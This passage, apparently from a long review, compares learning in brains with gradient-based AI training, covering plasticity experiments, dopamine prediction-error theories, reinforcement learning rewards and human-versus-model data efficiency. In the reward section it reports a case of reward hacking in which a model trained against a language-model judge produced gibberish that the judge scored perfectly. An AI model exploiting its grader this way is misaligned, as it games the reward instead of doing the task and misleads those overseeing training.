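Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, tested this in slices of mouse hippocampus. They stimulated the axons leading to a single neuron at 25 or 50 pulses a second and injected a lower or higher current into the neuron to match. Each pattern lasted 200 milliseconds, and the level of activity either stayed the same or changed halfway through. They repeated the pattern ten times, with gaps of 400 milliseconds, and measured the strength of the connection half an hour later.

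Suppose low activity counts as 1 and high activity as 2 on both sides of the synapse. A simple Hebbian rule multiplies the two activities in each half and adds the products, which gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 when activity rises. The temporal derivative rule subtracts the first product from the second, which gives 4 − 1 = 3. The last column of the table gives the measured strength (1 means no change) with its standard error.

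| Activity | Hebbian rule | Temporal derivative rule | Measured strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 5 | 3 | 1.42 ± 0.15 |
| High, then low | 5 | −3 | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| Low throughout | 2 | 0 | 1.12 ± 0.15 |
| High throughout | 8 | 0 | 1.09 ± 0.08 |

The first two rows differ by almost four standard errors. They would have matched if synapses responded only to total activity, so the order of events matters. But a synapse that gave more weight to recent activity would also distinguish a rise from a fall. High activity throughout should strengthen that kind of synapse at least as much as a rise does, so the crucial comparison is between those two conditions.

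It strengthened the synapses less, as O'Reilly's model predicts, but the published averages differ by only about 1.9 standard errors, with 12 cells in one group and 11 in the other. The result for low activity throughout is even less precise, and is compatible both with no change and with about as much strengthening as a rise produced. These results are encouraging for the model, but the evidence is a little weak for a claim that would overturn the standard account of plasticity.

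The experiment also changed the activity on both sides of the synapse together. In the two-weight network, feedback changes the hidden unit's activity while its input x stays the same, so the most relevant test would hold the incoming pulses steady and vary only the current in the receiving neuron. Jang and colleagues list the coordination of the two sides as an open question. They also found that the receiving neurons often fired less than intended, and they didn't test the two enzymes that O'Reilly thinks do the comparing.

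O'Reilly co-wrote the paper and, two days after it appeared, cited it as direct evidence for his theory of how the neocortex learns. The slices came from the hippocampus, not the neocortex, although Jang and colleagues argue that the same mechanism should operate in both. More importantly, the experimenters produced the rise and fall themselves. A synapse that responds to changes can take part in gradient learning if those changes carry errors, but experiments on slices cannot show whether they do. If the results hold up, they remove one objection to a family of models that includes O'Reilly's. This falls short of the "critical empirical support" for backpropagation that Jang and colleagues claim.

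### Different rules within one neuron

Jang and colleagues tested one group of synapses on each neuron, but synapses on the same neuron may follow different rules. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) followed individual synapses on pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 of the motor cortex as mice learned a movement. Synapses on the basal dendrites, near the cell body, tended to strengthen if they had been active when the cell fired. On the apical dendrites, strengthening depended on whether a synapse had been active together with its neighbours.

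This correlation could have a hidden common cause, so the researchers also blocked the cells from firing. The basal synapses then strengthened less, while plasticity in the apical dendrites continued as before. This makes it hard to argue that every synapse on the cell follows the classic Hebbian rule, which requires the cell to fire.

The result also doesn't fit easily with the simplest picture of backpropagation. In an ordinary artificial network, every weight leading into a unit changes by the same error times its own input, so all of them follow one rule. Takaki Komiyama says in UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* that the discovery "fundamentally changes the way we understand" how the brain solves credit assignment. That seems premature, because the dendritic models of gradient learning already give the two sets of branches different jobs, so we might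 expect them to follow different rules.

In those models, information about errors must reach the synapses that have to change. Neither of the rules that Wright and colleagues found includes an explicit error. Feedback could still supply one by altering when the cell fires or which neighbouring synapses are active together, but testing this would require recording the feedback during learning.

The basal result also affects how the brain-computer interface experiment can be interpreted. If some synapses can't strengthen unless their cell fires, inhibition that nearly silences the cell could block learning even if it removed no teaching signal.

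### Large changes from a single event

The hippocampus contains *place cells*, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. A cell can begin to fire at a location after a single plateau potential, a prolonged rise in voltage that starts in the dendrites far from the cell body. Synapses active within a few seconds before or after the plateau grow stronger. The next time the animal passes the same spot, those synapses can make the cell fire without another plateau. This strengthening is called *behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity* because it links events seconds apart, as behaviour often does. A classic Hebbian rule requires the neurons on both sides of a synapse to be active much closer together in time.

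If a mouse is running at 25 centimetres a second when a plateau occurs, it was half a metre further back two seconds earlier. Inputs that were active there can strengthen too, so the cell may start to fire well before the mouse reaches the place where the plateau happened. If the cell already had a preferred location, a plateau somewhere else can shift that location, because some of the old synapses weaken as others strengthen.

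This fits poorly with learning by small steps. The acute-angle condition guarantees improvement only when the changes are small, and here a single event transforms what a cell responds to. There is also no obvious error. Inputs from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region, drive the plateau, which seems to work like an instruction to fire at that location from then on, whatever the cell was doing before. A plateau close to an existing preferred location causes less strengthening and more weakening. This seems to depend on how strong each synapse already is, with weak ones tending to strengthen and strong ones to weaken, even though it looks like error correction.

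However, a single large step can be compatible with a gradient. Suppose a cell has ten inputs that are active at a certain place, each with an activity of 1 and a weight of 0, and the cell should respond there with an output of 1. The gradient for every weight is −1. A single step of size 0.1 raises each weight to 0.1 and the output to 1, which removes the whole error. If other places activate different inputs, the cell's responses there don't change. This works because there is only one layer of adjustable weights. In the two-weight network, where each weight's effect depends on the other, an oversized step made the loss far worse.

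O'Reilly interprets behavioural timescale plasticity along these lines, although he doesn't present it as gradient descent. He proposes that this plasticity quickly retrains output neurons to extract whatever information currently matters from internal representations that other synapses learned slowly. Engineers do something similar in reservoir computing, where they leave a complicated network fixed and train only its output layer. As support, O'Reilly cites evidence that the fast changes in the hippocampus are generally transient and that an inhibitory feedback loop limits them.

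His proposal is plausible, but it can be used to explain away much of the evidence against the theory. Any plasticity that doesn't look like backpropagation can be classed as fast output learning, while the slow gradient learning behind it remains to be found. Researchers have recently described a similar fast mechanism in layer 5 of the neocortex, and O'Reilly says it isn't yet clear what signal drives it. Francioni and colleagues recorded from the far dendrites of layer 5 cells, so the signals they found could belong to this fast mechanism rather than to slow gradient learning. This is perhaps less likely because the mice took days to learn.

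### Searching for gradients in human brain scans

All these experiments used mice, and most followed only a few cells or synapses at a time. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for gradients across the whole human brain, using existing recordings of people looking at photographs. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow, showed where the brain responded in eight people. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, showed when it responded in four others.

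The researchers' main artificial network was DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels. One copy of the network learns to match the output of a second, more slowly changing copy, and the mismatch between them is the loss. For each photograph, the researchers recorded the activity in the model's layers and the gradients that backpropagation would use to train it. They then tested how well a weighted sum of either predicted the brain's response to other photographs.

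If the brain sends backpropagated errors from higher areas to lower ones, the model's gradients should predict brain activity. They should predict it best at a slightly later time than the model's ordinary activity does, and they should match higher areas before lower ones.

The first prediction held for DINOv3 and seven other vision models. Gradients predicted some brain activity that the models' ordinary activity did not, especially in higher visual areas and between about 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared. But the gradients did not follow the predicted order. Gradients from all of DINOv3's layers matched the MEG signals best at the same moment, when the activity of its final layer also matched them best. Ordinary activity in the model's early layers tended to match brain areas near the start of the visual system, and activity in its later layers tended to match areas further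 on (r = 0.35). For gradients, this relationship was weakly reversed (r = −0.27, p = 0.04).

The positive result would probably have appeared even in a brain that never used a gradient. A weight's entry in the gradient depends on its input as well as on the error. In a large network, gradients contain detailed information about the image and how unusual it is for the model, and the brain may respond to the same things for other reasons. Raugel and colleagues used a weighted sum to try to remove the overlap between the gradients and the model's ordinary activity, but this method can't remove every relationship between the two.

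The negative result is more informative, but it counts mainly against theories in which errors pass down the visual system as a separate wave of activity. In O'Reilly's model, the errors are differences in the same activity that represents the image, so there is no separate wave to find. The recordings may also be too coarse. The researchers reduced the MEG data to 30 samples a second. Neither method can separate the layers of the cortex or measure activity inside a dendrite, where the mouse experiment found its signals.

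A more basic problem with using a frozen model, one whose weights stay fixed while researchers calculate how they would change, is that a gradient depends on the loss as well as on the image. In the two-weight network, when the output is 0.4, the rate for w1 is −0.48 if the target is 1 and +0.16 if the target is 0.2. DINOv3's loss compares two copies of DINOv3, whereas the people in the fMRI scanner were judging whether they had seen each picture before. Even if their brains were following the exact gradient of their own loss, that gradient could be very different from the model's.

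The results also depend on when the model is frozen. When Raugel and colleagues trained DINOv3 from scratch, the extra predictive power of its gradients peaked after 10,000 training steps, then declined over the rest of the 500,000-step run. Nobody knows which stage of training, if any, corresponds to an adult with decades of visual experience.

Above all, the study recorded brain responses to pictures but not what changed in anyone's brain afterwards, so it didn't measure learning. Its conclusion that brains and deep networks "likely rely on fundamentally different mechanisms" to learn is therefore stronger than the evidence. Elsewhere in the paper, Raugel and colleagues say more cautiously that their findings don't rule out gradient-based learning in the brain. A better test would be to record people's brains before and after they learned something, then check whether a model trained on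 the same task had changed in the same way. Researchers have already done this with the visual system of macaques.

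## Where does the learning signal come from in people and in machines?

Gradient descent reduces a loss, but the loss has to come from somewhere else. Engineers choose one before they train a machine. Nobody chooses one for a child, so a theory that brains follow gradients is incomplete until it explains what the brain's losses are and where they come from.

### A target for every token, or one score at the end

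Pretraining needs no teacher because the text supplies a target for every *token* (a word or part of a word), so the model gets a separate error for each one. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.25, seeing that token provides 2 bits of information, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. At that rate, a thousand-token passage provides 2,000 bits.

Reinforcement learning often uses problems with checkable answers, such as a sum with a known result or a program that has to pass a test. The model may write a thousand tokens and then receive only a pass or a fail. That result provides at most one bit of information, and it provides a full bit only when passing and failing are equally likely. If 3 attempts in 100 succeed, each result provides an average of 0.19 bits, or about 19 bits for all hundred.

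The comparison slightly overstates pretraining's advantage. Many of the 2,000 bits reflect arbitrary choices, such as which of two synonyms the writer preferred, while the single bit from the score indicates whether the answer was right. The score also applies to the model's own attempts, so the model can discover solutions that no person has written down.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy still considers such rewards a terrible way to learn, though better than what came before. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that learning from them amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw" (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He objects that when an attempt succeeds, training makes every token in it more likely, including any wrong turns on the way to the answer.

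A common version of the method subtracts the average score from each attempt's score and scales the change for every token in that attempt by the result. With 3 successes in 100, the average is 0.03, so each token in a successful attempt gets a push of +0.97 and each token in a failed one gets −0.03. A pointless detour in a successful attempt gets the same +0.97 as the step that solved the problem. But if that detour appears in only one of the three successes and in 32 of the 97 failures, its total push is 0.97 − 32 × 0.03, or 0.01, while a step that appears in all three successes and no failures gets 2.91. The pushes on wrong turns therefore mostly cancel out, but only over many attempts.

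Scoring each step separately would help, but the scores have to come from somewhere. Karpathy says that laboratories have tried using another language model as the judge, and that the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. In one case, the scores on a set of maths problems suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that was not in the judge's training data and that it happened to rate at 100%.

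Karpathy argues that a person who solves a problem reviews which parts went well, rather than making hundreds of attempts and reinforcing everything in the successful ones. He thinks people hardly use reinforcement learning for problem-solving and reserve it for motor skills such as throwing a ball through a hoop. This is his opinion, but it fits Smith and Ell's finding that people can easily learn a rule from summary feedback.

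### Predicting a reward before it comes

A learner can also make a thin reward go further by learning to predict it. *Temporal-difference learning*, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, extends the Rescorla–Wagner rule from whole trials to moments within a trial. The learner estimates the value V of each situation, meaning the total reward it expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. At each step it computes a *reward prediction error*:

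δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is any reward that has just arrived, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. The learner then moves V(now) a little in the direction of δ.

Suppose a tone sounds at an unpredictable time, a pause follows, and then juice worth 1 arrives. Let γ be 0.9. Every value starts at 0, and V(now) changes by half of δ each time. The value before the tone stays at 0 in this simplified example.

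| Moment | δ on trial 1 | δ on trial 2 | δ after long training | δ if the juice then fails to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone begins | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Tone gives way to the pause | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice is due | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial, the only error comes with the juice, and it raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, reaching the pause already produces a positive error. By the end of training, the pause is worth 1 and the tone 0.9, so the only error comes when the tone begins. If the animal had done something to make the tone sound, the error would reinforce that action immediately, before the juice arrived. This partly solves Karpathy's problem, because a single late reward now produces useful errors at earlier moments.

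The rule is close to gradient descent but not identical to it. Changing V(now) in proportion to δ is a gradient step on ½δ² if V(next) stays fixed. But V(next) is also one of the learner's estimates and can change, while the rule treats it as fixed.

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine neurons broadcast this error. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reviews the evidence. Between 55% and 80% of the midbrain dopamine neurons recorded in macaques fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. They didn't respond to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward didn't come, as in the last column of the table.

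Later experiments showed that dopamine can cause learning as well as accompany it. Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking procedure, and the rats then learned about the added cue, which blocking normally prevents. This is what should happen if the dopamine supplied the missing prediction error.

Still, δ is a single number, so dopamine could signal that things went better than expected without solving credit assignment. Many dopamine neurons also don't fit the formula. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, the fit is best in the pathway to the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain.

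### Does dopamine look forwards or backwards?

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) challenged the theory for that pathway in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They proposed that animals learn mainly by looking back. When something important happens, the animal checks its memory for cues that came before it more often than chance would explain. Suppose ten tones are each followed by a drop of juice, and ten more drops arrive without a tone. The tone predicts juice every time, but an animal looking back would find that a tone preceded only half of the drops. In their theory, dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning.

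The two theories make the same predictions for many classic experiments, including blocking, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests on which the predictions should differ. In the simplest, mice with no laboratory experience received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the response should be largest at first and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that setting. Instead, the response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they weren't slowly learning that sugar is good.

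In another test, mice received two cues in a row and then a reward. The researchers suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward. All the mice still learned the task, although in the researchers' temporal-difference model the suppression should have prevented any learning.

A commentator in The Transmitter objected that Jeong and colleagues had compared their theory only with fairly simple temporal-difference models. Such a model's predictions depend on how it divides time into situations, because it gives each situation its own value. A model that assigns no value to the wait between trials can't learn that free rewards have made waiting worthwhile.

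Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, taught mice that one odour meant a 75% chance of water. They then added water to previously blank trials. For some mice it came without warning, and for others a new odour signalled it. In both groups, half of all the water now followed the original odour, so simply looking back at how often that odour had preceded water gives the same answer for both. But unsignalled water reduced the mice's licking after the original odour, while signalled water did not. The dopamine response to that odour also fell much more when the added water was unsignalled.

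The formula for δ suggests why. Ignoring the discount, suppose the odour is worth 0.7 and waiting is worth 0.1, so the odour produces an error of 0.6. If free water raises the value of waiting to 0.4, the error falls to 0.3, even though the odour is still as good a predictor as before. The smaller effect of announced water is harder to explain. One model that Qian and colleagues tried, which assumes that mice time the whole task perfectly, wrongly predicts a similar fall in both groups. Their best model represents the wait differently.

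The commentary *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) concluded that these results reaffirm the prediction-error theory. Jeong and other researchers replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) that this interpretation is premature. The mice may have treated the two odours as alike because both came before the same water. If so, some odour still preceded every drop, which would protect the original association even if mice learn by looking back.

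Both sides can explain the odour experiment by adding an assumption about how the mice see the task. Jeong and colleagues complained in 2022 that a theorist who is free to choose the situations can make temporal-difference learning fit almost anything, and the same complaint now partly applies to their own reply. Qian and colleagues have a partial answer to it, because they used temporal-difference errors to train recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next, and the networks developed representations similar to those in their best hand-built model.

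A newer result is harder for the standard models to explain. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that animals learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, in direct proportion to the gap. If the gap is ten times as long, animals learn about ten times as much from each reward, so the total time needed to learn stays the same. An ordinary learning rule with a fixed step size should need roughly the same number of rewards whatever the gap, because its learning depends on the number of experiences. A theorist could let the step size grow with the gap, but would then need to explain why it grows.

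Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field to either significantly improve the temporal-difference account or abandon it. The dispute is about what dopamine measures, and it doesn't rule out a good deal of prediction-error learning. Even the theory of Jeong and colleagues includes prediction errors, in this case about the rates of events.

### Losses that evolution may have supplied

Rewards can't easily explain everything an infant learns. At six months, infants can tell individual monkey faces apart as well as human ones. By nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost much of their ability to tell monkey faces apart, although nobody rewards them for it. A loss based on predicting what comes next could drive this kind of learning, but the world contains endless things to predict, and most are of no use to a baby.

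Marblestone and colleagues think that the brain reduces many losses and that evolution supplied them. One area might reduce errors in movement while another reduces surprise in what the eyes see. An area can compute its own loss or receive one from elsewhere in the brain. The order in which the losses appear matters because learning from an early one can build what a later one needs.

In one proposed example, a brain area for faces might begin with a crude built-in detector, such as one for two dots above a line. This is enough to distinguish faces from everything else, so the area can then learn which expressions matter, using error signals from regions concerned with social rewards. Similarly, a duckling that imprints on its parent stores a template of the parent early on, then uses it to set goals that help it learn other skills, such as foraging.

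The proposal is attractive because it requires little genetic information. A detector for two dots above a line, for example, takes very little to specify. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits at two bits each, which is far too few to specify the strength of every synapse. Patel makes this point against the idea that evolution resembles pretraining, and suggests that evolution supplies a way of finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy's counterexample is the newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes. Evolution evidently builds in some skills more or less complete, so the animal doesn't need a loss function to learn them.

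There is some evidence for crude detectors. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, note that infants' preference for faces amounts to a preference for a dark T-shaped pattern on a white background. A preference about where to look changes the infant's data, but it isn't obviously a loss. Changing the data is closely related to changing the loss, because if learning reduces the total error over everything an infant sees, tripling the share of faces also triples their weight in that total. It may therefore be impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether evolution supplied a special loss for faces or a general loss and a habit of looking at them.

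### Choosing, copying and being told

Older learners have more control over their data, and the benefit can be large. Suppose a learner has 1,000 objects arranged by size and has to find the boundary between the small category and the large one. If the examples come at random, with repeats allowed, she can't be certain of the boundary until she has seen the objects on either side of it, which takes 1,500 examples on average. If she chooses which object to ask about, she can halve the range each time and finish in about ten questions. Each answer can still give her only one bit of information, but halving the range ensures that she gets the full bit.

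Children seem to have some awareness of what they don't know. In work by Lyons and Ghetti (2010), cited by Dupoux and colleagues, children used their own sense of uncertainty to decide when to seek help. Engineers use a similar signal in *active learning*, where a model's uncertainty determines which examples to label next.

Curiosity can direct this kind of choice even when the learner has no question to answer. The simplest version treats prediction error as a reward, so the learner seeks out whatever surprises it. But a coin toss is always unpredictable, so this learner would keep watching coin tosses forever. Rewarding *learning progress*, the rate at which the error falls, avoids this problem because the error doesn't fall for a coin toss, which can't be predicted, or for a blank wall, which is already predictable. Infants behave roughly as this predicts. Kidd and colleagues found in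 2012 that they pay most attention to visual sequences of intermediate complexity. In machines, curiosity rewards have worked mainly in video games, and Dupoux and colleagues describe their use in robots as limited.

In imitation, the learning signal comes from another person's example. A language model can copy the example directly because the text is made of the same tokens that the model produces. But a child who watches an adult sees only the movements, not the commands her own muscles would need. She must work out what the adult was trying to do, or how the adult's body maps onto hers. Engineers often avoid this difficulty by having a person operate the robot remotely, which records the commands directly.

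Children are also selective about what they copy. In an experiment by Gergely and colleagues (2002), infants watched an adult switch on a lamp with her forehead. They usually copied this action if her hands had been free, but more often used their own hands if hers had been occupied. The infants apparently learned from the adult's reason for the action as much as from the action itself.

Spoken instruction can be quicker still. If someone tells the learner that the boundary lies after object 417, she learns from one sentence what took her ten questions, provided she understands and believes it. In research that Harris and Corriveau reviewed in 2011, young children who had heard one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly tended to trust the accurate adult about new objects. The formula for gradient descent doesn't explain how a sentence changes synapses, or how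 trust should affect the size of that change.

### Who switches between the signals?

A child switches between these ways of learning all day. Dupoux and colleagues argue that current AI lacks this ability and relies on engineers to do the switching.

One proposal divides learning into two systems. *System A* learns from observation by predicting parts of its input from other parts, as in pretraining. It handles large amounts of data well, but it can't select what data to get next and has trouble distinguishing causes from correlations. *System B* learns from action by adjusting its actions to increase reward. It can discover new solutions, but it needs a great many attempts.

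Each system could compensate for the other's weaknesses. System A can compress raw images into a few useful features, so that System B has less to search through. It can also learn to predict the results of actions, which lets System B test plans in simulation. System A's prediction errors can serve as a curiosity reward for System B. System B can move the eyes or hands to get better data for System A. Some programs already combine the two, such as MuZero, which learned an internal model of board and video games and used it to plan its moves.

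The new part of the proposal is a controller, *System M*. It would monitor a few summary signals, such as uncertainty, prediction error or tiredness, and use them to change how the other parts are connected, without processing images or movements itself. High uncertainty might start exploration, and an adult's direct gaze might start learning from that adult. During sleep, the controller would disconnect the senses and muscles and replay stored memories to both systems. Dupoux and colleagues suggest that evolution fixed these switching rules, and that even learning at school can work through a fixed controller.

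In a language model, the switch from System A to System B happens once, when engineers decide to end pretraining and begin reinforcement learning. Engineers also select the data, write the rewards and judge whether training has worked. This is how the process usually works, though Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that programs already automate parts of it. For instance, some reinforcement learning systems replay past experiences more often if they produced large prediction errors.

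The paper contains no experiment, and Dupoux and colleagues call the architecture a blueprint that needs substantial further work. They suggest testing it by counting how many attempts a machine needs to learn a new video game, or how many hours of speech it needs to learn a language, and comparing the results with people's. Success would show that the design works, but not that brains contain a System M, because a different controller might do equally well.

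To build such a system, Dupoux and colleagues would use two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated learner lives its whole life under a fixed controller while Systems A and B learn. In the outer loop, a process like evolution adjusts the controller and the learner's starting state to improve a measure of fitness. Engineers would still write that measure and design the simulated worlds, so they would be choosing a loss for the outer loop instead of the inner one. The outer loop would also learn very slowly, because each lifetime counts as a single data point and the process might need millions. Dupoux and colleagues think that broad, fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

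## How much less data do people need, and why?

By adulthood, a person has heard or read roughly 200 million words. Engineers train the largest language models on tens of trillions of tokens or more, so the ratio is at least 50,000 to one. Most of the debate is about what this ratio measures, because a person and a model start with different knowledge and end up able to do different things.

### Counting the words

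Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that people hear and see about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 11.7 million words a year and 210 million by age 18, which he rounds to 200 million. He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human total, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times that total. Patel calls the gap close to a million-fold. That would require 200 trillion tokens, so his description holds only towards the top of his range.

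He also treats words and tokens as the same thing. An English word averages about 1.3 tokens, so correcting for this would lower the ratio by about a quarter, which hardly matters here.

Patel's rate is probably too high for children. Gilkerson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that children between two months and four years old hear a few million adult words a year. At four million a year, a child would hear 48 million words by the age of 12, compared with 140 million at Patel's rate. The 36 trillion tokens reported for Qwen 3, an open model, are 750,000 times the 48 million words and about 260,000 times the 140 million.

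A more serious problem is that sample efficiency compares the data two learners need to reach the same level, but a frontier model and a twelve-year-old know different things. The model can answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, and some of its trillions of training tokens go toward that breadth. The ratio of its data to the child's therefore overstates how much more a network would need to learn only what the child knows about language.

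### Training a network on a child's share of words

BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests this more directly. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes its two standard tracks, which limit a language model's training data to 100 million and 10 million words. A child might encounter roughly 100 million words by early adolescence. The 2026 competition also has a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

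The limits apply to the amount of text, and a model may train on the same text several times. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives separate limits on the total words a model may process, counting repeats, of 1 billion in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller. A model in the larger track can therefore process five times as many words as Patel's adult has encountered. The rules don't limit computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out.

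The best systems don't learn much like children. In 2025, the winner of the smaller track on language tasks was a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. It can use the words on both sides of a gap, whereas a listener hears them in order. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 18 teams. All three track winners were models that read a whole passage at once, though a left-to-right model came third overall. The winner of the language-understanding track scored 60.99, but such scores rank the systems against one another and don't directly measure how close any of them is to a child.

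According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the standard tracks have mainly tested syntax. If a network does well on those tests, 100 million words are enough for gradient descent to learn the grammar tested, and the gap for that grammar is far smaller than 50,000. But grammar is only part of what a child can do with language, and a child learns it from conversation rather than from ten passes through a fixed collection of text.

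### What could evolution have supplied?

One explanation is that people start with a prior that evolution built over hundreds of millions of years, while a network starts with random weights. Patel's objection about the size of the genome applies here too. The genome takes up 0.75 gigabytes at two bits a letter, while a model with 5 trillion weights takes up 10,000 gigabytes at two bytes a weight, about 13,000 times as much.

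This is a good argument against inheriting the kind of knowledge that a trained network stores in its weights, but a weaker one against inherited priors in general, because a prior can be very short and still greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose a network looks for edges at 10,000 places in an image, using detectors with nine weights each. If every place has its own detector, the network has 90,000 weights to learn, and each image gives each detector one example. If every place shares the same nine weights, each image gives them 10,000 examples. The instruction "use the same weights everywhere" fits in one sentence, and engineers have built it into image networks for decades.

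Lee and colleagues (2026) found something similar with language models. They first trained a model on 160 million tokens of wordless patterns generated by simple random rules. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. Presumably it had learned to look for hidden rules, which is useful in text too. That gain is small compared with a factor of 50,000, but it shows that a useful prior doesn't have to contain any facts about the world.

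Patel accepts that evolution shaped how people learn. He and his opponents disagree mainly about how much of the data gap evolution can explain, and the size of the genome can't settle that.

### Eyes, ears and hands

Counting only words leaves out nearly everything a child takes in. Koch and colleagues (2006), extrapolating from recordings of guinea pig cells, estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. By age 12, a child has been awake for roughly 200 million seconds, so one eye has delivered about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits. A training set of 36 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, comes to about 6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so by this count the child has had more data than the model.

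Patel instead counts the same experience as tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The two estimates are compatible if each of his tokens stands for tens of thousands of bits from the eye, which isn't absurd, since what we see changes little from one moment to the next. At 100 billion tokens, the gap would be a factor of 100 to 1,000 instead of 50,000 to 500,000.

His main reply is that blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, although they miss most or much of this input. Vision probably makes up more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain. If the quantity of data explained human learning, losing vision should severely impair learning, but it doesn't. People who are both deaf and blind are even stronger evidence.

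That counts against explanations that depend on the number of bits, but it doesn't show that sensory experience is unimportant. A blind child can learn from touch and movement that objects are solid, stay where people leave them and fall when dropped. If a learner can learn the same things through several senses, it may need at least one of those senses, but no particular one. A model trained only on text has none of them, and must work out what "heavy" means from how people use the word.

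Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still become fully capable adults. He offers no count. Deaf children with signing parents may see language for much of the day, but they miss most of the speech that hearing children overhear, so their total is plausibly lower. A lower human total would widen the gap between people and language models.

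### What a player already knows

Adults bring a great deal of knowledge to a new task, whatever the origin of that knowledge. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this helps. The researchers built a game in which a character must climb platforms, avoid spikes and an angry pink creature, pick up a key and reach a door. They then changed how things looked while keeping the layout, rules and shortest route the same. For each version, they recruited 120 players online. The players knew which keys to press but not the goal.

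| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths in the game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an odd sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangerous things look pleasant, and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
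| Objects are plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues about objects are hidden together | 20 | 40 |

Knowing that keys open doors helped players, but the more general assumptions helped more. Players lost the most time when they couldn't tell which parts of the screen were objects worth visiting, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike. With all the cues hidden, they moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, which suggests that a typical player would need more than 20 minutes.

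Comparing people with a machine suggests that prior knowledge explains only part of the human advantage, though this result is often cited as strong evidence that the advantage lies there. Dubey and colleagues also made a smaller game, because the large one was too hard for the learning programs of the time. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 with unfamiliar textures. A reinforcement learning program with a curiosity reward needed about 4 million actions with either set of textures. Changing the textures therefore reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. If hiding everything also slowed people elevenfold in the small game, as it did in the large one, they would still be ahead by a factor of more than 100.

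However, the players in the hardest version had lost only their visual cues about objects. They still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves the character left, and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues made an even harder version for themselves, with gravity reversed and the keys scrambled. They had played an earlier version hundreds of times and still found the new one extremely hard to finish. The remaining hundredfold difference could therefore come from more prior knowledge, a better way of learning, or both, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

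Dubey and colleagues' game experiment also can't show where the players' knowledge came from. Infants seem to treat things as bounded objects by about two months, group them by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues note that this order roughly matches how much each assumption helped their players. An assumption that appears as early as two months may be inborn, but infants that age have also already seen a lot of data they could have learned it from.

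Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, players saw a princess and went straight to her, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Would a larger network need less data?

A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion weights. Larger networks usually learn more from each token, so people may need less data simply because their networks are bigger. Patel argues that no increase in a model's size could make up the difference in data, and his argument depends on a formula that we can check.

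Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the losses of more than 400 models (one of the models they trained was called Chinchilla, and the formula usually goes by that name):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

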